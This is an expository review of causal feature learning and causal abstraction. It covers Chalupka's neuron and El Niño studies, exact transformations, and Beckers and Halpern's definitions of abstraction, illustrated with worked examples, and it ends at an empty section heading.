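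In his other simulation, which is closer to neuroscience, Chalupka generated 10,000 images showing a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or only noise, in equal numbers, and simulated the response of 100 neurons to each. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire in a single pulse with probability 0.8. A vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a rhythm of 30 beats per second, also with probability 0.8. The other half did not respond to the images but sometimes fell into a rhythm of their own. Chalupka shuffled the order of the neurons, which made the patterns hard to see by eye. Because he had chosen the images himself and there was no hidden common cause, the data were experimental. The algorithm recovered the kinds of image and the kinds of response, and it did not pick up the conspicuous but unrelated rhythm in the second half of the neurons.

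The recovered cause has four states, one for each combination of bars. Chalupka gets two causes with two states each by coarsening the effect. If we record only whether there was a pulse, images with both bars have the same effect as images with a horizontal bar alone, and the four states reduce to horizontal bar and no horizontal bar. If we record only the rhythm, they reduce to vertical bar and no vertical bar. He calls the resulting pairs subsidiary causes and effects. "Vertical bar" and "pulse" are not such a pair, because when a vertical bar is added to an image, a pulse occurs 80% of the time if the new image also has a horizontal bar, and never if it doesn't.

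Chalupka thinks that almost no system has subsidiary causes, since they require exact agreement between the probabilities of different states. He therefore takes their presence as a strong sign of separate physical mechanisms. The simulation has two such mechanisms, and the chance of both a pulse and a rhythm after an image with both bars is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Finding the subsidiary causes required searching every possible coarsening of the effect, which soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows.

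### Finding El Niño

The researchers knew the answer in all these examples because they had built it in. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, tried the method on real measurements. El Niño is a warming of the eastern Pacific that occurs every three to seven years, when the winds that normally push surface water westward weaken. La Niña is the opposite phase. Climate scientists define both by the sea temperature in one region of the Pacific, and the definition has changed over the years. The researchers reasoned that if El Niño and La Niña are real large-scale phenomena and not just conventions, a method that had never been given the definition should still find them.

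"Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data" uses wind and sea-surface temperature over the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014, taken from a climate model fitted to the available observations. Weekly averaging gave 13,140 maps of each, on a grid of 9 by 55 points. The paper treats the wind as the cause and the temperature in the same week as the effect, and sets the number of states to four for each.

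Estimating the probability of every temperature map given every wind map was infeasible, so the researchers used a neural network to predict the average temperature map for each wind map and grouped the wind maps by these predictions. This method can group winds that have different effects but the same average, such as one that always brings mild water and one that brings hot or cold water equally often. They judged this risk smaller than the risk of estimating the full probabilities badly.

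Two of the four temperature states matched El Niño and La Niña. In about 75% of the weeks in the El Niño state, the region used to define these events was at least half a degree warmer than usual for the time of year. In about 85% of the weeks in the La Niña state, it was at least half a degree colder than usual. The other two states were a warm and a cold pattern off the American coast. The El Niño state occurred only when the wind over the western equatorial Pacific was unusually westerly, and then about a quarter of the time.

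| State of the wind | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Ordinary clustering, which groups maps that look alike, did not find El Niño, whether the researchers applied it to the temperature maps alone or to the wind and temperature maps together. Even with up to 16 groups, it never picked out El Niño and La Niña more precisely than causal feature learning did. Clustering separates maps by their largest differences, while causal feature learning separates them only by differences that bear on the relation between wind and temperature. For example, if two quantities each fall into two clumps but are independent of each other, clustering finds four groups,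 while causal feature learning finds a single state of the cause.

The researchers called their choice of four states "rather arbitrary", so they repeated the analysis with every number from 2 to 16. With two or three states, the method missed both El Niño and La Niña. With more than four, it still found both, and mostly divided their states into finer ones. The researchers mention that some climate scientists also recognise several types of El Niño.

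They also shuffled the maps in time, which destroys any relation between wind and temperature. All four wind states then gave nearly the same probabilities, as they should, and El Niño disappeared. But the temperature maps still fell into three or four states, because some groups of maps were more common than others and the method requires maps in the same state to have equal probabilities. The method can therefore find several effect states even when the wind has no effect on temperature.

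The researchers were cautious about calling the original result causal. Their data were purely observational, and they weren't sure it was reasonable to treat wind as the cause and temperature as the effect, since warm water also changes the wind. The coarsening theorem doesn't cover such feedback. The researchers proposed to test their variables in a detailed climate model by changing the wind from one state to another and seeing whether El Niño became more likely.

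Elsewhere in the paper they argued, less carefully, that the method prevents ambiguous manipulations even on observational data, because the theorem guarantees that two wind maps in the same cell have the same effect on the temperature state. But the theorem can't guarantee this in a system with feedback, and even without feedback it depends on the assumption that ties are not coincidences. The study does show that El Niño stands out in the relation between wind and temperature, and that a method without the official definition can find it, though the researchers chose the region, the weekly averages, the direction of influence and the absence of a time lag.

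### Since 2017

Chalupka's thesis lists learning without experiments, continuous macro-variables, and feedback as open problems. Jenna Kahn and Iman Wahle have since built on Chalupka's code to write CFL, a Python package that makes the method easier to use. CFL's *What is Causal Feature Learning?* describes the aim as finding a small number of macro-states for use in testing causal hypotheses. This fairly describes what the method can do with observational data alone, which is to produce candidate distinctions. The experiments in steps 4 and 5 are needed to determine which of them are causal.

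Kinney and Watson's *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* adapts the method so that the right amount of coarsening also depends on what a decision-maker cares about. In his talk, Eberhardt suggested applying the original method to brain scans to find large-scale features of neural activity that cause behaviour. Psychologists could then check whether these features correspond to familiar variables such as extraversion, which they currently measure with questionnaires.

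In social science, variables such as race, gender and socioeconomic status are so closely linked that it is unclear how anyone could change one without changing the others. Some researchers argue that such variables should be treated as macro-variables, built from lower-level features that people can manipulate. Causal feature learning is an obvious way to build them, but it assumes that every variable takes a limited number of separate values, and much social data, such as income, is continuous. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) shows that the corrected coarsening theorem extends to continuous variables if their values are first sorted into bins.

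The method then treats each bin as a single state, which it can merge with others but can't divide. If a bin mixes people whom an intervention would affect differently, the resulting macro-variable will be ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. Narrower bins reduce this risk but leave fewer people in each, which makes the probabilities harder to estimate and accidental ties harder to detect.

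## When do a detailed and a coarse causal model agree?

Causal feature learning builds one cause and one effect out of raw data. Most causal models have more variables, and their users usually start with coarse variables they already have. An economist with a model of inflation and unemployment, for example, did not derive either variable from records of individual purchases, so she needs a way to check whether her model agrees with a more detailed one.

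In 2017, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues proposed a check called an exact transformation, which requires two models of the same system to agree about the effects of interventions. Suppose one model of a gas predicts how heating changes its temperature and pressure, and another predicts how heating changes the motion of every molecule. Calculating the temperature and pressure from those motions should give the same answer as the first model. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) still uses exact transformation as the definition of agreement between models.

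### Two routes to the same answer

The definition uses two causal models, each with its own allowed interventions, and two maps between them. The state map, τ, sends each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one. The intervention map, ω, sends each allowed intervention on the detailed model to an allowed intervention on the coarse one.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the definition as a comparison of two routes. On the first route, we carry out an intervention i in the detailed model, which gives a probability for every detailed state, and then use τ to add up the probabilities of all the detailed states that belong to the same coarse state. On the second route, we translate i into ω(i) and carry that out in the coarse model. The transformation is exact if both routes give the same distribution for every allowed i:

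τ(P(detailed states | do(i))) = P(coarse states | do(ω(i)))

The allowed interventions normally include doing nothing, so the models must also agree on what people will observe without intervening.

For example, in the room with two light bulbs and a window, let N be the number of lit bulbs, and keep L for whether the room is light. In the coarse model, N is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the room is light if N is above 0 or the window lets in light. Without intervention, the chance of light is 7/8 in both models. If someone removes both bulbs, the chance is 1/2 in the detailed model, and do(N = 0) gives the same chance in the coarse model.

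The coarse model has no intervention that corresponds to removing only the first bulb. Removing it leaves N at 0 or 1 with equal probability. This differs from doing nothing, because N can no longer be 2. It also differs from intervening on N or L, which would make that variable constant, because both still vary. The coarse model is exact if the allowed interventions are "do nothing" and "remove both bulbs", but no model over N and L is exact if removing one bulb is also allowed.

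The definition compares distributions and doesn't mention the graphs. Zennaro's review of such definitions, *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022), points out that they constrain the coarse graph only indirectly, through the distributions the coarse model has to reproduce. One micro-variable may also contribute to several macro-variables.

### Why the intervention map must meet two conditions

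Rubenstein and colleagues require ω to be surjective, so every allowed intervention on the coarse model corresponds to at least one on the detailed model. If people can physically carry out the detailed interventions, they can carry out the coarse ones too. Without this condition, the bulb model could include do(N = 2) among its allowed interventions, although nobody in the story can switch a bulb on. The detailed model would then have no corresponding intervention against which to check the coarse model's prediction.

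They also require ω to be order-preserving, which they regard as one of the main ideas of their paper. One intervention comes before another if the second sets all the same variables to the same values, and possibly sets others. Removing the first bulb comes before removing both, because you can go from the first to the second without undoing anything. Order preservation means that if i comes before j, then ω(i) comes before or equals ω(j). As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains, if a detailed intervention maps to one that sets X and Z, then an intervention that extends it can't map to one that sets only X, or that sets Z to a different value.

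Rubenstein and colleagues give two examples of what goes wrong otherwise. Both are sets of equations, but a story makes each easier to follow.

An example of the first is a room that gains or loses an amount of heat X1 through its walls. A perfect climate-control system supplies X2 = −X1, so the total is always zero. The change in temperature, X3, is the total plus random disturbances. The allowed interventions are doing nothing, switching off the system, and switching off the system and insulating the walls completely. The coarse model replaces X1 and X2 with their total, which varies just as X1 does when nobody intervenes.

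| Detailed model | Total heat | Coarse intervention with the same distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | always 0 | set the total to 0 |
| Switch off the system | varies | do nothing |
| Switch off the system and insulate the walls | always 0 | set the total to 0 |

The distributions match for all three interventions, so the equation holds, and ω is surjective. But the coarse model represents an untouched room as one where somebody has intervened, and it represents a room as untouched when somebody has switched off the climate control.

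We could avoid this by requiring that doing nothing always maps to doing nothing, but the second example shows that this isn't enough. One lamp always gives 1 unit of light, and a second lamp varies in brightness. A light meter shows their total, plus some error. The allowed interventions are doing nothing, removing the second lamp, and removing both. In a coarse model that contains only the total and the meter reading, these correspond to doing nothing, setting the total to 1, and setting the total to 0. Again, all the distributions match.

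Suppose someone has removed the second lamp and wonders what would happen if she removed the first as well. In the detailed model, this adds a second action to the one she has taken. In the coarse model, she has set the total to 1, and setting it to 0 would mean reversing that. The coarse model gets each intervention right on its own but is wrong about which interventions can follow others. If ω is order-preserving, people can use the coarse model to reason about further interventions after the first.

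In the lamp example, the condition rules out every coarse model over the total and the reading. Removing the second lamp holds the total at 1, so it has to map to an intervention that sets the total to 1. Removing both lamps has to map to an intervention that sets the total to 0, which cannot extend one that sets it to 1. The same is true of the heated room, for a similar reason.

Requiring the converse of order preservation would be too strong, because the coarse model could then never treat two different detailed interventions as the same. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, leave order preservation out of their definition of an exact transformation. They suggest it may be more natural to require ω to respect sequences, so that the translation of two interventions in sequence is the sequence of their translations. This requirement implies order preservation,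 so it also rules out both examples.

### Leaving variables out

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that three common ways of simplifying a model are exact under suitable conditions. Applying one exact transformation after another also gives an exact transformation of the original model, so a researcher can drop some variables and then average the rest if each step is exact.

The simplest way to make a causal model coarser is to leave variables out. A modeller can always drop a variable that causes nothing else in the model. In the gas grill example, she could drop the variable for how well the meat is cooked, and the rest of the model would be just as accurate.

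If the model has no loops and no allowed intervention sets a variable, she can also drop that variable by substituting its equation wherever it appears. If nobody sets the gas level directly, the grill needs only Flame = Gas connected × Gas knob × Igniter. But if someone could attach a gas bottle straight to the burner, the flame would depend on the igniter even with the knob at 0. No intervention on the remaining variables reproduces that without moving the knob from 0.

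This result explains why scientists can ignore downstream effects, skip the intermediate steps of a mechanism, and treat earlier causes as noise. The result holds only because Rubenstein and colleagues let the noise terms depend on one another, which the usual definition of an SCM doesn't. If we drop age from a model of children's height and vocabulary, for example, the noise terms of the two remaining variables become correlated. The smaller model is still exact if nobody intervenes on age, but an algorithm that assumes no hidden common causes would get its graph wrong. Exactness therefore doesn't guarantee that the variables suit the usual methods of causal discovery.

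### When is an average a good variable?

The second simplification replaces groups of variables with their averages. Suppose there are n causes, W1 to Wn, and m effects, Z1 to Zm. Each Z is a weighted sum of the Ws plus noise. The weights form a matrix, A, with a row for each effect and a column for each cause. The allowed interventions set nothing, all the Ws, all the Zs, or both.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the averages of W and Z form an exact transformation if every column of A has the same sum, a. A column's sum is the total that one unit of the corresponding W adds to the Zs, so when the sums are equal, one unit of any W adds the same total.

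For example, take two causes and two effects, and ignore the noise:

| Rows of A | Column sums | Average of Z when W = (1, 3) | Average of Z when W = (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (2, 3) | 3 and 3 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 3) | 1 and 3 | 5 | 2 |

The settings W = (1, 3) and W = (4, 0) both have an average of 2. With the first table, they give Z = (1, 11) and Z = (4, 8), which both average 6. With the second table, they give Z = (1, 9) and Z = (4, 0), which average 5 and 2, so the average of W has no single effect on the average of Z.

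In general, adding up all the Zs counts each W a times, because each column sums to a, so the total of Z is a times the total of W, plus noise. The total of W is n times its average, and the total of Z is m times its average, so the average of Z is (an/m) times the average of W, plus noise. The 2017 paper mistakenly prints the coefficient as a/m in both the theorem and its proof. In the example, a/m would be 1.5 and would give an average of 3 instead of 6. Beckers and Halpern give the correct coefficient, and the theorem holds with it.

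The condition on the columns is strict. If a neuroscientist averages the activity of many neurons in each of two brain regions, the condition holds only if every neuron in the first region has the same total influence on the second. This closely resembles Tsao and colleagues' condition for years of schooling, that each component has the same effect per unit of the total.

When the condition fails, an average can even give the wrong direction for an effect. All the weights in the second table are positive or zero, so raising either W never lowers any Z. But changing W from (1, 3) to (5, 0) raises the average of W from 2 to 2.5 and lowers the average of Z from 5 to 2.5. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) finds a similar problem in economics, where researchers often use treatments that combine several versions, such as years of schooling. Even if a study assigns the treatment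 at random, the estimated effect is generally a weighted average of the versions' effects in which some weights may be negative. The estimate can therefore be negative even when every version has a positive effect.

### Why not change one variable in the group?

The theorem allows interventions on all the Ws together, but not on one of them alone. Suppose someone sets W1 to 1 and leaves W2 alone. The average of W is then (1 + W2)/2, which still varies, so this intervention doesn't set the average to a value. It also isn't the same as doing nothing, unless W1 was always 1. If the model allowed this intervention, the transformation would no longer be exact, even with the first table.

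Beckers and Halpern use an election to show that whether two models agree can depend on which interventions are allowed. The election has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The coarse model records how many people in each group vote yes and which side wins. It is an exact transformation of the detailed model if the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements. But if someone could make a particular voter vote yes, it isn't clear which intervention on the coarse model would correspond to that, since the other 32 votes in the group still vary.

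This follows partly from defining an intervention as setting a variable to a constant. Lorenz and Tull also allow interventions that replace an equation with something other than a constant. With the first table, the average of Z is 3 times the average of W plus noise, however the Ws get their values. If the noise in Z is independent of the Ws, setting W1 to 1 could therefore count as an intervention that changes the distribution of the average of W. The broader definition wouldn't help in general with the second table, because there the average of Z depends on which W changes.

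### Where do loops come from?

The third simplification replaces a process over time with the state it settles into. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, play music every evening. Ann plays at half the volume Ben used the evening before, plus 3, and Ben plays at half the volume Ann used the evening before. If both start from silence, Ann's volume goes 3, 3, 3.75, 3.75 and so on towards 4, and Ben's goes 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.875 and so on towards 2.

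The detailed model has a variable for each person on each evening, and all its arrows point from one evening to the next. The coarse model has only the two final volumes:

- Ann = Ben/2 + 3
- Ben = Ann/2

This graph has a loop, since each volume causes the other. If someone holds Ann's volume at 10 every evening, Ben's settles at 5, and the coarse model gives the same answer when we replace Ann's equation with Ann = 10. If someone holds Ben's volume at 10, Ann's settles at 8 in both models.

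Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for any number of variables. Each variable at the next step is a weighted sum of all the variables now, plus noise: X(t+1) = A X(t) + E. The weights must form a contraction, meaning that each step brings any two possible states closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The process then forgets where it started. In the coarse model, the equation for variable i is

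Yi = (Σ_{j≠i} Aij Yj + Ei) / (1 − Aii)

where dividing by 1 − Aii accounts for the variable's influence on its own next value.

This gives one meaning to causal models with loops. The loop summarises a process in which all the causes come before their effects, so two variables can affect each other without doing so at the same moment, which would be hard to make sense of. Spirtes showed that a loop can also come from a poor choice of variables, so we can't infer feedback over time from a loop alone.

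The theorem assumes that the noise stays the same at every step, which suits a system that settles much faster than its surroundings change. It also allows only interventions that hold a variable at one value for all time. If someone made Ann play at 10 and 0 on alternate evenings, Ben's volume would never settle, and there would be no final state to map. Rubenstein and colleagues say the weighted sums can be replaced with some nonlinear rules, but the coarse equations are then harder to write down. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) extends the idea to systems that settle into a stable distribution of states instead of a single state.

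Many real systems don't meet the requirement that the process end in the same state wherever it starts. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, study a basic reaction in which an enzyme binds to a chemical, the substrate, and converts it into a product. Substrate flows in and product flows out. The total amount of enzyme, bound and unbound, never changes, so the final concentrations depend on how much enzyme was there at the start.

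No SCM over the four final concentrations in an enzyme reaction (substrate, free enzyme, bound enzyme and product) gets the effects of all interventions right. If we hold three concentrations fixed and let the fourth settle, the value it settles at determines its equation. Doing this for each concentration gives four equations, but none of them includes the initial amount of enzyme. The equations therefore have many solutions, and nothing in the model determines which one the reaction will reach.

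According to Blom and colleagues, the approach of Rubenstein and colleagues can cover such systems only by limiting the interventions or by giving up a unique equilibrium. They propose models made of constraints, each of which holds under specified interventions. For example, the total amount of enzyme stays the same unless someone intervenes on its free or bound form. These models cover the reaction completely, but they did not yet have a graph that could be read like that of an SCM.

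### Cholesterol again

Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations arise from inexact transformations, with total cholesterol as their main example. The state map adds HDL and LDL and leaves heart disease unchanged. Setting HDL high and LDL low gives a medium total, as does the reverse, so both interventions must map to the same coarse intervention. The two detailed interventions give heart disease probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, but the coarse intervention gives only one probability, so no equation for heart disease in the coarse model can match both.

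In the second example of Spirtes and Scheines, both mixtures of HDL and LDL give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. Total cholesterol then passes the test if every allowed intervention sets both HDL and LDL and the coarse model contains only total cholesterol and heart disease. Total cholesterol fails if the coarse model also contains Disease 1, which depends on HDL alone.

Total cholesterol might work as a variable in the first example if we allowed fewer interventions. Suppose doctors had only one drug, which always produced the harmful mixture. Raising the total to medium would then be unambiguous, and an exact coarse model exists. It uses correlated noise to account for the difference between the 0.8 among treated patients and the 0.61 among untreated people with the same total.

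But if the only drug produced the protective mixture, no coarse model would be exact. Without treatment, about 27 in 100 people have a medium total and develop heart disease. In any SCM over the total and heart disease, setting the total to medium makes no difference to people whose total would have been medium anyway. Any such model therefore predicts that at least 27 in 100 people would develop the disease under the intervention, but only 10 in 100 would with the drug. Having only one way to set a variable removes the ambiguity, but the drug may still change something the variable leaves out.

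### Many models can pass

A detailed model usually has many exact transformations, and Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among them. They mention that causal feature learning has algorithms for finding a coarse model, but only for discrete variables. They also leave open how to trade accuracy against simplicity, which matters because a small, slightly wrong model may be more useful than a large, exact one.

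A wide range of models pass. At one extreme, every model is an exact transformation of itself. At the other, we can map every state to the same value and every intervention to "do nothing". The coarse model then has one variable that never changes, and it is exact because its predictions cannot be wrong.

The definition also doesn't determine which of two equally informative descriptions is better. Spirtes's two particles can be described by their positions, P1 and P2, or by two mixtures of those positions, Q1 and Q2. If the allowed interventions are to do nothing or to set both positions, each description is an exact transformation of the other. If moving particle 1 alone is also allowed, the Q description is no longer an exact transformation of the P description, because Q1 and Q2 both still vary with the position of particle 2. Similarly, if interventions on Q1 alone are allowed, the P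 description is not an exact transformation of the Q description. The definition therefore favours whichever variables the allowed interventions can set one at a time.

Rubenstein and colleagues emphasise that every transformation they prove exact depends on the set of allowed interventions and would stop being exact if that set were larger. In his doctoral thesis, *Pragmatism and Variable Transformations in Causal Modelling* (2019), Weichwald concludes that researchers should choose the interventions to suit the task, and that there is "no true all-purpose causal model".

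The 2017 paper similarly remarks that there is no such thing as a "correct" model, and that it is "turtles all the way down". An exact transformation shows that a coarse model agrees with a detailed one, but the detailed model may itself describe the system poorly. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an online explanation of the paper, suggests stopping at a model we already trust, such as one from physics. For LDL and HDL, it bases that trust on experiments in which different ways of producing the same levels seemed to have the same effect on the heart, but those experiments cover only the ways that someone has tried.

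## What does a coarse model have to satisfy to count as an abstraction?

Two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. This happens with the gas grill and cholesterol models if the only allowed intervention on either is to do nothing and their outside factors never vary. The grill then always ends up with well-done meat, and the patient always has low HDL, high LDL and heart disease. One state map sends every grill state to the one patient state that occurs, and another sends every patient state to the one grill state that occurs. The distributions match in both directions, so each model counts as a coarse version of the other.

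Beckers and Halpern give a general form of this example and conclude that exact transformation doesn't capture what abstraction is. They strengthen the definition in four steps:

| Definition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Intervening and then coarsening gives the same distribution as coarsening and then intervening |
| Uniform transformation | This holds whatever the probabilities of the outside factors |
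| τ-abstraction | The state map reaches every coarse state and fixes the intervention map |
| Strong abstraction | Every coarse intervention has a detailed counterpart, and the models agree on every detailed intervention that has a translation |
| Constructive abstraction | Each macro-variable comes from its own separate group of micro-variables |

### When the probabilities hide a difference

Suppose a lamp lights only if its switch is on and there is power, and the power supply is an outside factor. A coarse model leaves out the power and sets Lamp = Switch. As long as the power never fails, the coarse model is an exact transformation. If the power can fail, switching the lamp on sometimes leaves it dark, and no distribution over the coarse model's outside factors can reproduce that.

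A uniform transformation rules out the lamp model. It requires that for every distribution over the detailed model's outside factors, some distribution over the coarse model's outside factors makes the transformation exact. Beckers and Halpern prove that, for a given state map and intervention map, this amounts to a match in each individual case. There must be a function τ_U that translates each setting u of the detailed outside factors into a setting of the coarse ones, so that

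τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every allowed intervention i. Here M_L(u, i) is the state the detailed model reaches when the outside factors have the values u and someone carries out i, and M_H gives the same for the coarse model. Two models can no longer agree on average while disagreeing about particular patients.

This does not rule out Beckers and Halpern's pair of unrelated models, the grill and the patient, although they say it does. The state map sends every state of the grill to the same state of the patient. Whatever happens to the grill, we can choose the patient's outside factors so that the patient is certain to be in that state. The next definition adds the condition that excludes this pair.

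### When the two maps disagree

Suppose two models both contain a switch and a lamp, each on or off. In the first, the lamp follows the switch. In the second, the two are unconnected, and separate outside factors control them. Experimenters can set the switch in the first model, but in the second they can only set the switch and the lamp together, both on or both off.

The state map leaves every state as it is, and the intervention map translates "set the switch to on" as "set the switch and the lamp to on". The results match in both directions, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although the switch affects the lamp in only one of them. The predictions about these few interventions are all correct, but Beckers and Halpern object that the state map treats the variables of the two models as the same, while the intervention map doesn't.

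A coarse model can also contain more than the detailed one. Suppose we add a variable Mode to the gas grill model, with an arrow into every other variable. The grill works as usual when Mode is 1, and the equations can be anything when Mode is 0. If the state map sends each state of the ordinary grill to the same state with Mode = 1, the larger model is a uniform transformation of the smaller one, because it can give Mode = 0 a probability of zero.

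Beckers and Halpern deal with both problems by deriving the intervention map from the state map τ. Let Rst(x) be the set of all detailed states in which the variables X have the values x, and let Rst(y) be the set of all coarse states in which the macro-variables Y have the values y. Then do(X = x) translates to do(Y = y) when applying τ to every state in Rst(x) gives exactly the set Rst(y), or τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y). If this holds for no choice of Y and y, the intervention has no translation.

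For the room with two light bulbs, where N is the number of lit bulbs and L records whether the room is light, the rule gives these translations:

| Detailed intervention | Possible values of N | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0, 1, 2 | Do nothing |
| Remove the first bulb | 0, 1 | None |
| Remove both bulbs | 0 | do(N = 0) |

L can take either value in every row, because the rule allows every combination of values for the variables that the intervention doesn't fix, regardless of the equations. The intervention map automatically preserves order, since extending an intervention can only shrink the set of compatible states.

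A coarse model is a τ-abstraction of a detailed one if it meets three conditions. The state map must reach every coarse state, and τ_U must reach every setting of the coarse outside factors. The match in individual cases must hold under the derived intervention map. The allowed interventions on the coarse model must be exactly the translations of those on the detailed one. The grill and patient examples fail because the state map reaches only one coarse state. The model with Mode fails because the state map never reaches Mode = 0. The switch and lamp example fails because "set the switch" now translates as "set the switch", which the second model doesn't allow.

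### Testing every intervention

The modeller still chooses the allowed interventions, and a short enough list can let almost any coarse model qualify. Strong abstraction removes this choice. It requires every possible intervention on the coarse model to be the translation of some detailed intervention, and the match to hold for every detailed intervention that has a translation.

Energy fails this test. In Beckers and Halpern's example, the detailed model describes an object by its mass m, velocity v and height h, and the coarse model describes it by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. A 1 kg object moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy and 9.81 joules of potential energy. Changing its mass to 2 kg doubles both. But a 2 kg object can still have any pair of energies, depending on its velocity and height, so the rule maps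 "set the mass to 2 kg" to "do nothing" in the coarse model. The coarse model can't give both the original and the doubled energies for the same intervention.

The mass contributes to both energies, much as the middle coin contributed to both counts of heads. Beckers and Halpern still consider the energy model a useful τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions are to do nothing or to set mass, velocity and height together.

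Their other example is a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white. One macro-variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another counts those in the left half. Each count can be anything from 0 to 5,000, but the halves share a quarter of the picture, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500. If the whole upper half is black, for example, the left count is at least 2,500. So some coarse interventions, such as setting the upper count to 5,000 and the left count to 0, have no counterpart among interventions on the pixels.

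We can still set both counts at once, and a model restricted to such interventions could be useful if a viewer's reaction depended on both. Beckers and Halpern point out that a single count of the black pixels anywhere in the two halves would be a strong abstraction. Separate counts for the top-left, top-right and bottom-left quarters would also work, and we could calculate both original counts from them.

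### Constructive abstraction and the 99 voters

These repairs give each macro-variable its own pixels, which is the idea behind constructive abstraction. Divide the micro-variables into groups Z1 to Zn, one for each macro-variable Y1 to Yn, and put any that the coarse model ignores into a leftover group. Each macro-variable is a function of its own group, so

τ(z1, …, zn, leftovers) = (τ1(z1), …, τn(zn)).

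Beckers and Halpern call a strong abstraction constructive if its state map has this form, and they expect constructive abstractions to be the most useful kind in practice.

For example, in the election with 99 voters, the coarse model keeps both advertisements, and each group's yes count depends only on that group's 33 votes. The winning side depends only on the total number of yes votes, which the detailed model includes as a separate variable. Every macro-variable therefore has its own group of micro-variables, and every micro-variable belongs to one of these groups.

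Earlier, we allowed interventions only on the advertisements, and this made the coarse model a τ-abstraction. To make it constructive, we must also allow people to set all 33 votes in a group, to set the total directly, and to combine any of these. Suppose someone sets the groups to 20, 18 and 12 yes votes, so the total is 50 and yes wins. There are more than 570 million ways to choose the 20 yes voters in the first group, and the coarse model is right about all of them because the result depends only on the total. If voter 3 were a mayor whose vote swayed people in another group, it would matter whether she was among the 20, and the coarse model would fail.

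An intervention that sets only voter 3's vote has no counterpart in the coarse model. If she votes yes, her group has between 1 and 33 yes votes, but an intervention in the coarse model either fixes the group's total or leaves it free to be anything from 0 to 33. Strong abstraction therefore places no condition on this intervention.

Beckers and Halpern stipulate that voters in the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way, but their definition doesn't require this, so three groups chosen alphabetically would also satisfy it. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, define another kind of abstraction for which the choice of groups does matter. Given the number of people in a group who voted yes, the probability that they were any particular people must not depend on which advertisements ran. This holds if members of a group respond alike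 and independently, because if 20 of them vote yes, every set of 20 members is equally likely to be the yes voters, whichever advertisements ran. It can fail for alphabetical groups, because an advertisement aimed at young people would make the yes voters more likely to be young.

*Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) applies constructive abstraction to the problem of treatments that come in several versions. A detailed model records whether someone took 300, 400, 500 or 600 mg of aspirin, and a coarse one records only whether they took any. The coarse model is a constructive abstraction as long as each person's outcome would be the same at all four doses, and it isn't enough for the population's average outcome to be the same.

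Under the definition as written, the average of two or more quantities that can take any value is never a strong abstraction, and so never a constructive one. Beckers and Halpern seem to have missed this, since they describe the averages in the theorem of Rubenstein and colleagues as a constructive abstraction. If someone sets W1 to 1 and leaves the other Ws free, the average can still be any number, so the rule translates this intervention as "do nothing". But setting W1 does change the average, so the match fails. Votes avoid this problem only because they are limited to yes and no. A simple remedy is to test only interventions on whole groups.

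### Are all strong abstractions constructive?

Beckers and Halpern conjecture that a coarse model can be correct about every intervention only if each of its variables is built from a separate group of fine-grained variables. They haven't proved it, and say it may need "a few minor technical conditions".

Englberger and Dhami say they have counterexamples. In one, each of the two macro-variables mixes the two micro-variables, as Q1 and Q2 mix the positions of two particles. This isn't a strong abstraction under Beckers and Halpern's definition, because do(Q1 = 7) has no counterpart among the interventions on the particles. Fixing one particle leaves both mixtures free to vary, and fixing both particles fixes both mixtures, so no intervention sets Q1 and leaves Q2 free. Their other example has three macro-variables along three directions in a plane. Any two of these determine the third, so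 the state map can't reach every coarse state.

The conjecture does need a condition, though, as a variation on one of Beckers and Halpern's examples shows. Suppose there are three bulbs. One macro-variable records whether bulb 1 or bulb 3 is lit, and another whether bulb 2 or bulb 3 is lit. Beckers and Halpern show that this isn't a strong abstraction if bulb 3 is sometimes lit by itself, because the rule translates "switch off bulb 3" as "do nothing", although switching it off can change both macro-variables. But suppose that all three bulbs stay off unless someone lights them. The rule then translates 24 of the 27 possible interventions, counting doing nothing, and the two models give the same result for all 24. The macro-variables are therefore a strong abstraction, but not a constructive one, because bulb 3 contributes to both.

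This counterexample no longer works if the outside factors can put the detailed model into every state. Under that condition, the conjecture holds at least when neither model has arrows. Suppose a micro-variable Z contributes to two macro-variables. An intervention that sets only one of them can't fix Z, because fixing Z would sometimes change the other. So interventions that leave Z alone can give the macro-variables any combination of values. Fixing Z then rules out no coarse state, so the rule translates it as "do nothing". But fixing Z sometimes changes a macro-variable, so the abstraction isn't strong.

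With arrows, fixing one micro-variable can change others, and this argument no longer works. The general conjecture appears to be still open.

### Interventions that aren't constants

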